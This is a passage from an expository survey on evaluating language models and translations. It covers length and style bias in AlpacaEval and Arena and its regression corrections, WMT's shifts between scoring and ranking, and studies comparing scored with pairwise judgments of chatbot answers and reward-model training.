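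AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown similar biases in their data. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit the bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a single added instruction could change a model's win rate. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. The request for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, moving it from just behind two rival models to well ahead of them.

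### Predicting the result at equal length

Dubois and colleagues estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They used a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a win by adding up separate influences on its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing). An even contest has log-odds of zero.

The regression adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model's difference in strength:

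log-odds of beating the baseline = strength difference + length term + prompt term

The length term is *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*), where *d* is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is how much length matters. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76*φ* and any length beyond that adds at most another 0.24*φ*. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for the baseline, and for differences in how much this affects each model.

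Dubois and colleagues correct the win rate by fitting the regression to the judge's preferences, setting the length term to zero, and averaging the predicted chance of a win across prompts. Every term changes sign when the two models swap places, so a model still scores exactly 50% against itself.

Suppose a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on 80% of prompts and shorter by the same amount on the other 20%, and all the prompts are equally hard.

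| Model's answer | Share of prompts | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 80% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Shorter | 20% | 30% | −0.85 |
| Equal length (predicted) | – | 44.5% | −0.22 |

The raw win rate is 54%. The strength difference is the midpoint of the two log-odds, −0.22, and length adds 0.63 to it or subtracts 0.63 from it. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 44.5%, so the model goes from slightly better than the baseline to slightly worse.

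Averaging the two win rates would give 45%, almost the same answer. Dubois and colleagues also tested this simpler method, but it becomes unstable when a model's outputs are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because it then relies on very few prompts.

### What the correction changed

| Model | Win rate of brief answers, raw → corrected | Ordinary answers, raw → corrected | Detailed answers, raw → corrected |
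|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral but less well for the others. Measured in log-odds, it removed nearly 80% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's brief and detailed answers, but only about 40% of Claude 2.1's. The remaining gap could be bias that the regression missed, or a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful.

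Models with shorter answers generally rose in the ranking after the length correction. Before the correction, an open model from Snorkel had a higher win rate than Claude 3 Opus, 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. Afterwards it trailed Opus, 30.0% to 40.4%.

The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement was not conclusive (*p* = 0.07). Arena did not correct for length at the time. If its voters had favored longer answers as strongly as the model judge did, correcting AlpacaEval would probably have made the two rankings less alike. The result therefore suggests that length influenced the judge more than the voters.

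Developers can also try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which raised its win rate from an uncorrected 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty on large values of *φ*, which reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

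### Arena's style control

Arena applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes a Bradley–Terry regression with four extra features: length in tokens (words or parts of words), headings, bold text and lists. For each feature, the regression uses

(amount in answer A − amount in answer B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

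This makes the difference relative. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets a length value of 0.33, while 520 against 500 gets only 0.02. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients were comparable.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

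Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length raises an even chance of winning to 56%. That is equivalent to about 43 Elo points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. The effect on a model's score would be smaller, because models' average lengths usually differ less than individual answers do.

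The layout coefficients were much larger when the regression left out length. Answers with lists and headings tend to be longer, so without a length term, the layout coefficients include some of the effect of length.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
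| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

Llama 3.1 405B's overall rank did not change, although LMSYS writes that the model rose substantially. Claude 3 Opus did rise, mostly because of the control for layout. Controlling for layout alone moved it from 16th to 8th, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th. Controlling for a feature with a small coefficient can still change a model's rank considerably if the model uses that feature unusually little.

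Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the search ranking has used the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, by default since August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control is the default for ordinary chat. LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

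In May 2026, Arena used the same approach for two other biases, adding a term to the regression for each. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models, and found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

### When the longer answer is better

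The main objection to these corrections is that longer answers may win because they contain more of what people want. The regression only detects that longer answers win more often, so its length coefficient combines two things:

length coefficient = preference for length itself + value of the content that comes with it

Setting the length term to zero removes the judge's preference for longer answers, but also any real quality that comes with length. In the worked example, the model might have written longer answers on the subjects it knew best. Its 60% and 30% win rates would then reflect its knowledge, and the raw 54% would be a fairer result than 44.5%. The prompt term wouldn't fix this, because it measures how hard a prompt is in general, not what one model knows. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer longer and better.

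Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a control that may remove real quality. Its leaderboard uses votes from people who don't see the models' names while they compare answers. Voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th. But Claude's reasoning versions were slower because they did more thinking, and they beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts, so the control probably removed some of the benefit of that thinking.

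Controlling for layout was easier to justify than controlling for length, because a missing heading is weak evidence of how much a model knows. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text when Scale AI accessed it through the API, and it rose from 9th to 5th when Scale AI controlled for layout alone.

Length falls between these cases. In Scale AI's votes, answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw figures don't separate the effect of length from the strength of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote some of the longest answers and ranked first before correction. Controlling for length moved it to fourth. Whether that ranking is fairer depends on what the extra text contained.

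Hu, Song and colleagues argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They had GPT-4 judge variations of its own answers against the originals. Answers pasted three times over, which were longer but no more informative, won less than half the time. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

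The judge rejected responses made of three copies of the same text, so it did not reward every kind of length. But such copying is an obvious mistake, and the judge might still reward a few fluent paragraphs of filler. Hu and colleagues also measured information by how unpredictable the text was, given the prompt. An invented statistic can be as unpredictable as a true one, so text with more information by this measure is not necessarily more useful.

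They instead propose comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. This avoids the regression, but a model still gets no credit for giving a fuller answer when the question needs one.

The best defence of length correction is that it reduces developers' incentive to make answers longer. Dubois and colleagues point out that length may begin as a fair sign of quality and stop being one when developers optimise for it. Adding words is much easier than adding knowledge, so a leaderboard that rewards length will encourage longer answers. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Someone choosing a chatbot may prefer the raw ranking, since they will have to read the chatbot's answers at their actual length.

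### Adding words without adding content

An experiment can separate length from content better than a regression can. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a longer version of an answer to each of 100 questions from Arena. Three people, along with several reward models and model judges, judged each pair. The models preferred the longer answer about 60% of the time. Of the five features tested, the model judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

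The longer answers were supposed to add only words, but at least one also added content. The short version of that answer lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day, suggests jogging or cycling, and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A judge who preferred it might have done so for those details.

Rewriting can also make unintended changes to an answer, such as correcting its typos. *RATE* (2024) therefore rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original length, then compares the two rewrites, since both have been through the same process. With this method, the apparent length bias of reward models seemed to come mainly from careless measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting and still found some preference for length.

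*Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguished padding from useful length by testing pairs in which the longer answer contained filler and pairs in which the shorter answer was missing some of the content. All five model judges usually preferred the complete answer when the other was missing content, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. In the filler pairs, three judges favoured the padded answers (bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude preferred the shorter answers (−0.12). A fixed length penalty would make Claude's bias worse, whereas a regression fitted to Claude's own judgments could adjust in favour of longer answers.

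*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 model judges, all of which had bias scores below 0.011. It suggests that the problem has shrunk over the past two generations of models. The paper used a single marking guide and a different measure of bias, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in *Judging the Judges*. Newer judges may well be better, but developers would still need to test the particular judge and prompt they plan to use.

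### Does length matter more in comparisons or in scores?

Most of this evidence comes from pairwise comparisons, so it cannot show whether scoring answers one at a time would reduce the bias. Reward models score answers this way, and those tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues departed most from people's preferences on vagueness and jargon. The model judges that compared answers departed most on length and vagueness. Comparison may therefore make length more of a problem, but the two groups consisted of different models, and the reward models had themselves been trained on comparisons.

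Tripathi and colleagues provide a better test of scoring against pairwise comparison, since they used model judges for both. Differences in style seldom changed the scores but usually decided the choices. However, rounding scores can hide a small bias, including one toward longer answers. If scores have a noise of 0.5 points, as in the first worked example, Arena's 56% win rate for a longer answer corresponds to a gain of only 0.11 points.

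Votes from Arena and Scale AI show that people tend to choose longer answers, but neither site asked the same people to score the answers separately. Hsee's dictionary study suggests that length might matter less in separate scoring, since the number of entries mattered much only to students who saw both dictionaries. An answer's length is similarly hard to judge without another answer to compare it with. A second answer can also reveal what the first left out, so comparison may make people respond more to both padding and useful detail.

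## Translations marked alone and side by side by professionals

People who vote on chatbot answers often have nothing to check them against. Translators have the original text, so they can tell whether a fluent sentence has the right meaning. Researchers have asked professionals to judge the same translations both alone and side by side, which tests more directly whether comparison helps people notice mistakes.

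### Twenty years of changing formats

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition in which people judge translations from many systems. Its organisers have changed the format of these judgments several times.

| Year | What the judges did |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Scored translations for meaning and fluency on five-point scales |
| 2007–2016 | Ranked up to five translations of the same sentence |
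| 2017 | Scored one translation from 0 to 100 |
| 2025 | Marked the errors in one translation, then scored it |
| 2026 | Marked the errors in several translations on one screen, then scored each |

Song and colleagues recount that rankings replaced five-point scales because judges agreed more when they ranked. But agreement was still modest. In *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016), judges ranked translations from unnamed systems, shown in random order with the original and a human translation. Agreement between judges averaged 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When judges ranked the same translations twice, their agreement with themselves was only 0.53.

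In 2016 the organisers also tried scoring. Crowd workers read one translation next to a human reference and moved a slider to show how well it expressed the same meaning. The systems' average scores correlated with the official rankings at 0.92 to 0.997. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, estimated that scoring a system would take about 2.5 hours instead of 8.

Scoring became the official method in 2017. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, say that scoring simplified the task because judges needed to know only one language. It also avoided a bias in the rankings against translations that often appeared beside very good ones.

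Neither reason implies that people judge a translation more accurately when they see it alone. In the 2016 trial, the organisers discarded about half of the scores for meaning because the workers who gave them had not reliably marked down deliberately damaged translations. The workers could also see a reference translation, so this was not fully separate evaluation in Hsee's sense.

As systems improved, the scores began to place good human translations below machine ones, which Song and colleagues call a mistake. In 2021 WMT introduced a method in which experts mark individual errors. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that by 2025 professionals marked errors in every language pair and also gave an overall score in most of them. WMT (2026) then announced one of the year's largest changes, a return to comparison, this time combined with marking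 errors.

### An early test of ratings against comparisons

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) tested the two formats on computer-written English. The texts were weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs, descriptions of pictured furniture and faces, and Wikipedia introductions in which a program had chosen how to refer to people. Some readers rated one text at a time. Others saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, moving it further for a stronger preference. Both groups gave separate judgements of clarity and fluency.

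The table gives the readers' agreement on Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Texts | Clarity, rated | Clarity, compared | Fluency, rated | Fluency, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Picture descriptions | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Comparison increased agreement on clarity for all three kinds of text but hardly changed agreement on fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that readers found clarity harder to rate, which would fit Hsee's theory. If fluency is easy to judge alone, comparison may help readers judge content more than style. But clarity is different from correctness, since a clear weather forecast can still be wrong.

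The picture descriptions also show differences in readers' leniency cancelling out in comparisons. When readers rated single descriptions, scores varied more between readers than between systems. When they compared descriptions, the differences between readers almost disappeared.

Belz and Kow also report that comparison found more significant differences between systems than rating did, but this evidence is weaker. For the picture descriptions, comparison found 19 differences in clarity out of a possible 28, while rating found 7, but the readers made 3,136 comparisons and only 896 ratings. The Wikipedia experiments collected 300 judgments in each format, and comparison found more differences in clarity (26 instead of 19, out of 45) but slightly fewer in fluency (24 instead of 27).

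### How translators mark errors

Song and colleagues tested comparison with and without error marking. Professional translators judged machine translations of news articles in three formats:

- **Marking alone:** they marked the errors in one translation.
- **Marking side by side:** they marked the errors in two translations of the same passage.
- **Choosing:** they said which of two translations was better or much better, or that they were about the same, without marking errors.

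The marking scheme is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Translators highlight each error, give it a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and call it major if it significantly changes the meaning and minor if it does not. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for gibberish.

Suppose the German original is "Der Vertrag endet am 3. Mai", which means that the contract ends on 3 May.

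| Translation | Errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The contract begins on 3 May. | "begins" (major, accuracy) | 5 |
| The contract end on 3 May | "end" (minor, grammar); no full stop (minor, punctuation) | 1.1 |

The first translation reads better but gets a much larger penalty. The scheme only subtracts points for faults, so fluent style cannot make up for a wrong meaning. This holds whether translators mark translations one at a time or side by side, provided they notice the error. When they instead choose the better of two translations, no such rule applies, and they decide for themselves how much style should count.

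The experiment covered five pairs of systems translating from Chinese to English and five from English to German. Song and colleagues picked pairs with about equal scores on an automatic measure, because small differences are the hardest to judge. One of the English-to-German "systems" was a human translator. Three translators judged each passage, and the same three judged it in every format.

### Agreement between translators

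To compare the formats, Song and colleagues reduced each translator's verdict on a pair to a win for one side or a tie. They then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking alone | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
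| Choosing | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Choosing between two translations barely improved agreement over marking each alone, with gains in alpha of 0.020 and 0.006. Marking side by side raised alpha by 0.033 and, for German, by 0.125, the only large improvement. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, an alpha of 0.24 would mean that two translators agreed on 62% of pairs, and 0.36 would mean 68%.

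Song and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and they acknowledge that the side-by-side formats did not significantly increase agreement among experts. They also excluded the passages judged by one Chinese-to-English translator who had marked far more errors than the others, which left 220 of 377 passages. The German figures are based on only 104 passages.

Still, the pattern suggests that seeing a second translation does little to help judges agree unless they must also identify the errors. Song and colleagues think this is because translators who choose between translations must weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. Two translators who notice the same errors can still choose differently if one cares more about style. The marking scheme removes that source of disagreement by fixing the penalty for each error.

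The benefit of choosing may also depend on passage length. In the shortest third of the English-to-German passages, which averaged 11 words, agreement was 0.19 for marking alone and 0.31 for choosing. In the longest third, which averaged 129 words, it was 0.23 for marking alone and 0.16 for choosing. Each third contains about 35 passages, so the figures are rough. Many chatbot answers are longer than 129 words, so the results for short passages may not apply well to them.

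### Marking the same error twice

Two translations often contain the same mistake. If a translator marks "arabica" as a minor error in one translation of a sentence about Brazilian coffee, they should also mark it in another that uses the word in the same way. Otherwise only one system is penalized, and for a major error this creates a false difference of 5 points.

Song and colleagues measured how often translators marked errors consistently when two translations shared wording. They did this for pairs shown side by side and for other pairs of systems, whose translations the same people had judged on different screens.

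| Pairs of systems | Marking alone | Marking side by side | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% | 40.7 points |
| Chinese to English, not shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% | 20.1 points |
| English to German, shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% | 33.6 points |
| English to German, not shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% | 17.9 points |

Consistency also rose for systems that the translators never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the translators' general standards. But the translators marked translations singly in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so they may simply have become more consistent over the year.

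The pairs not shown together can be used to account for this. Even if all of their increase came from the passage of time, seeing two translations together would still have added about 21 points for Chinese and 16 for German. This is strong evidence that comparison makes marking more consistent, though marking the same harmless word as an error in both translations would also count as consistent.

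Ties also became more common when translators marked errors side by side, rising from 7% to 17% of passages for Chinese and from 7% to 12% for German. We would expect this if side-by-side marking removes false differences.

### Noticing mistakes of meaning

For Chinese to English, translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations together than when they saw one alone. Part of the increase came from relabelling errors that they had earlier classed as terminology or style. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that the translators had not marked at all when they saw the translation alone. The effect was probably smaller for the other systems.

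On average, each Chinese-to-English translator marked about 2,900 errors when viewing translations alone and 2,600 when viewing them side by side, even counting the person whose passages the researchers excluded. The translators therefore did not simply become harsher, and comparison seems to have shifted their attention towards serious mistakes of meaning.

The proportions of error types hardly changed for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that the two languages are similar enough for fluency to be the main difficulty, whereas Chinese and English differ more, which leaves more room for errors in meaning.

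The Chinese result is the best evidence so far that a second answer can lead a rater to find an error in the first, as in the hopeful version of the first section's worked example. When two translations differ in meaning, the translator can check the original to settle which is right. People comparing chatbot answers may have neither a source text nor training in finding errors. Song and colleagues also did not deliberately pair fluent mistranslations with clumsy correct ones, so their results cannot show how much comparison reduces the advantage of a fluent style.

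### Stable rankings, unstable verdicts

All three formats put the same system ahead in all five Chinese-to-English pairs and in four of the five English-to-German pairs. In the remaining pair, choosing the better translation favoured the other system, but not significantly. These were ten separate comparisons between similar systems, not a full ranking.

Verdicts on individual passages were much less stable. Any two formats agreed on which translation was better, or that the translations tied, only 54% to 65% of the time. Averaging over many passages removed most of these disagreements.

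Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in each one alone. Choosing found a significant difference in eight of the ten pairs, while each marking format found a significant difference in six. Choosing may have picked up real differences that the error scores missed, but the result would have been the same if the translators all preferred smoother phrasing.

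### Several translations on one screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) developed the format that WMT (2026) adopted. Annotators mark major and minor errors in several translations of the same document and score each translation from 0 to 100. The researchers tested the format with professional translators on ten English-to-Japanese translations of each document, nine by machines and one by a human.

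| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Errors marked per passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Showing three translations at once reduced annotation time by 31% and brought different annotators' scores closer together. But individual annotators were no more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their scores differed by an average of 10.5 points with three translations on screen and 9.7 with one.

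Zouhar and colleagues argue that annotators miss errors when they see only one translation, but the annotators in their study marked fewer errors when they saw several. They may have stopped marking things that were not errors, or overlooked real errors because they were working faster. Without an independent list of the errors, we cannot tell which.

A translation also scored slightly lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. This bias was one reason WMT dropped rankings in 2017, but Zouhar and colleagues consider the effect here too small to matter for the final ranking. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference.

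The human translation came fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, 4.9 points behind the leading system. It came third, less than 2 points behind, when they saw three or four at once. Song and colleagues' German results point away from one possible explanation, that comparison exposed errors beneath the machines' fluent phrasing. In their study, the human translation clearly led GPT-4 when translators marked each alone, but had almost no lead when they marked the two side by side. It was clearly ahead again when they simply chose between the two.

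## The same chatbot answers rated and ranked

Many of the translators' verdicts on individual passages changed with the format. Bansal and colleagues had found the same with chatbot answers in 2023, in one of the first direct tests of scoring against pairwise comparison.

Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of them. For 500 of the pairs, thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored the answers one at a time on the same scale, and another thirteen chose between the two answers or called them equal. Four people judged each item.

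To compare the formats, the researchers turned each pair of scores into a choice. If answer A scored 5 and answer B scored 4, A wins, and equal scores tie. For human ratings, they averaged three scores per answer and rounded to a whole number. For human choices, they took the majority verdict of three people who compared the answers directly. The rounding is crude, because averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5 and tie, while 4.33 and 4.67 become 4 and 5 and produce a winner, although they are closer together.

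The two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its tables make clear which is which.)

| Verdicts from scores and choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in scores only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in choices only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

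About three quarters of the human disagreements therefore involve a tie in one format, and the two formats produced opposite winners for only one pair in seven. This is a much milder conflict than "59.4% disagreement" suggests. Even when both formats produced a winner, though, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

The ties in GPT-3.5's choices are the 47% of pairs on which its choice flipped with the order of the answers. It could not call two answers equal, because its prompt allowed only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". So much of GPT-3.5's disagreement with itself may be position bias.

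GPT-4 did a little better, but the formats still disagreed on 50% of pairs. Newer model judges still score inconsistently. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each answer ten times and found that at least 20% of scores differed from the judge's most common score for that answer.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

People also disagree with one another when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three choosers with the verdict of a fourth and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scores and choices agreed outright in 40.6% of cases, and only one of them gave a tie in another 45.0%, so their agreement by the same rule is 40.6% + 45.0% / 2 = 63.1%. Changing the format therefore altered the verdict about as often as asking one more person did.

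So noise could account for most of the headline figure, but probably not all of it. A majority of three is steadier than one person's opinion, so if scores and choices measured the same thing equally well, two groups of three should agree more often than a group of three and a single person. Neither figure shows much agreement, since random verdicts with the same numbers of wins and ties would agree about 56% of the time in the comparison of formats.

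The pairs were hard to judge because the same model wrote both answers. People's scores for the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average when the higher-scored answer was also the one chosen, and by 1.28 points when the other answer was chosen. We would expect this from noise, but also from a small effect of format, which could only change the result when the two answers were close.

People have agreed more often about other answers. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. The corresponding figures for scores and choices in the Alpaca experiment are 41% and 66%, but the answers in each of Zheng's pairs may have been easier to tell apart.

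In a further test, Bansal and colleagues had judges score both answers side by side. These scores disagreed with the scores for single answers on 58% of pairs. Both sets were scores, so asking for a choice instead of a number can't explain the disagreement. Either seeing the second answer changed how judges saw the first, or the scores were noisy. Scoring the single answers twice would have distinguished these explanations, but the researchers do not report doing so.

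### Density or accuracy?

In their abstract, the researchers write that people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing between answers. If true, this would be good evidence that comparison directs attention to content. But the claim rests on explanations that people wrote for 50 pairs, and most of the published examples suggest the opposite.

One instruction was to explain what the video game series *Age of Empires* is, and it came with an encyclopedia passage. The first answer summarised the passage, while the second copied it almost word for word up to the length limit. All three annotators who compared the answers preferred the copy because it contained more information. The people who scored the answers gave the summary 5 and the copy 4, and one of them complained that the second answer "simply copies the input".

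Both answers break off mid-sentence. People who scored them marked each one down for this, but a fault or label that both answers share doesn't affect which one people prefer in a comparison.

Another instruction gave strict rules for writing a fill-in-the-blank question. Two of the three choosers preferred the longer answer, one of them because the shorter one was boring. The longer answer broke nearly every rule and scored 2, while the shorter one scored 4. The researchers comment that choosers liked the longer answer for its density, but this explanation contradicts their abstract. In the third published disagreement, the two answers are equally long.

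The larger sample doesn't support the claim either. Higher-scoring answers did not consistently have more words or more distinct words. The answers people chose averaged 49.5 words, the same as those they rejected. The claim about density and accuracy deserves almost no confidence. The two examples fit better with Hsee's dictionary results, where the amount of content mattered more once people could compare, but two examples are not much evidence for that.

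The two formats agreed on a simple factual question. Asked for Manchester United's leading goalscorer, Alpaca named Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals, in one answer and "Sir. Ralph Chapman", with 414, in another. All three people who compared the two answers chose Rooney, one after checking Google. The three people who saw only the Chapman answer each gave it 1 out of 7. The false answer's confident tone didn't help it in either format, presumably because the answer was easy to check. Unlike later experiments with model judges, this study did not vary the tone of the answers, so its data can't show whether confidence helps when checking is harder.

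### What each format taught the chatbot

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using GPT-3.5's judgments because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest from 64 Alpaca answers. Judges compared the selected answers with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people chose between the answers, a random Alpaca answer had a win rate of 33.9% against DaVinci-003. The score-trained model's picks reached 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, and the choice-trained model's picks reached 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were about 5 points for the score-trained model's picks and 4.3 for the choice-trained model's.

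The researchers conclude that an evaluation favours the model trained on data in the same format. The human judgments support only half of this conclusion well. The choice-trained model led by 5.9 points when people chose between answers, which is about two standard errors, but it trailed by 0.7 points when they scored answers, which is far too small to count as a difference.

They repeated the test with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

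| Test | Judge | Lead of choice-trained model, judged by choices | Lead, judged by scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | People | 5.9 points | −0.7 |
| Different type of reward model | GPT-3.5 | 3.4 points | −5.7 |
| Chatbot retrained on the picks | GPT-3.5 | 1.3 points | −1.0 |
| Scores converted to choices before training | GPT-3.5 | 2.3 points | −4.0 |

The direction was the same every time. The original reward models differed in their training formulas as well as their data, but the last row shows the same pattern when both used the same formula. However, GPT-3.5 both supplied the training data and scored the results, so a reward model could have done well by learning GPT-3.5's scoring habits, such as favoring a certain layout. The human test avoids this circularity, but its evidence is weaker.

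If the effect proved reliable, it would mean that developers who train and test with the same format overestimate their progress as measured by the other format, but it would not show which format is better.

### When the same people score and choose

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which the same people scored and compared the same answers. Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers and scored each answer on helpfulness and four other qualities. The annotator then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

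The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This doesn't show that scores and choices would agree if people gave them separately, so the apparent conflict with the Alpaca experiment may not be real. These annotators scored with both answers in view and chose immediately afterwards, and someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 3 will seldom prefer the 3. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart.

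In the dataset, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a consistent preference for one answer. Many of the "ties in scores only" in the Alpaca experiment may likewise have been differences too small to show on a seven-point scale.

The annotators' instructions also limited the role of style. Annotators were to consider first whether an answer followed the prompt, then whether it was correct, and only then its layout and clarity. They were to search the web when unsure and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Like the translators' fixed penalties, such rules set in advance how much style should count, whether answers are rated or ranked.

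Wang and colleagues used the data to train reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The weighted version changes the usual Bradley–Terry training in one way:

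penalty = strength × −log(predicted chance of the annotator's choice)

Strength is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a mistake about a large difference is weighted three times as heavily in training as the same mistake about a slight one. With this change, choices did about as well as scores. A gap of 0.3 is only around ten test pairs. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in it.

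### Does training need more than choices?

Most developers still train on choices, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and many discard the strength of each preference even when they have collected it. Several recent papers argue that this loses information that more choices cannot replace.

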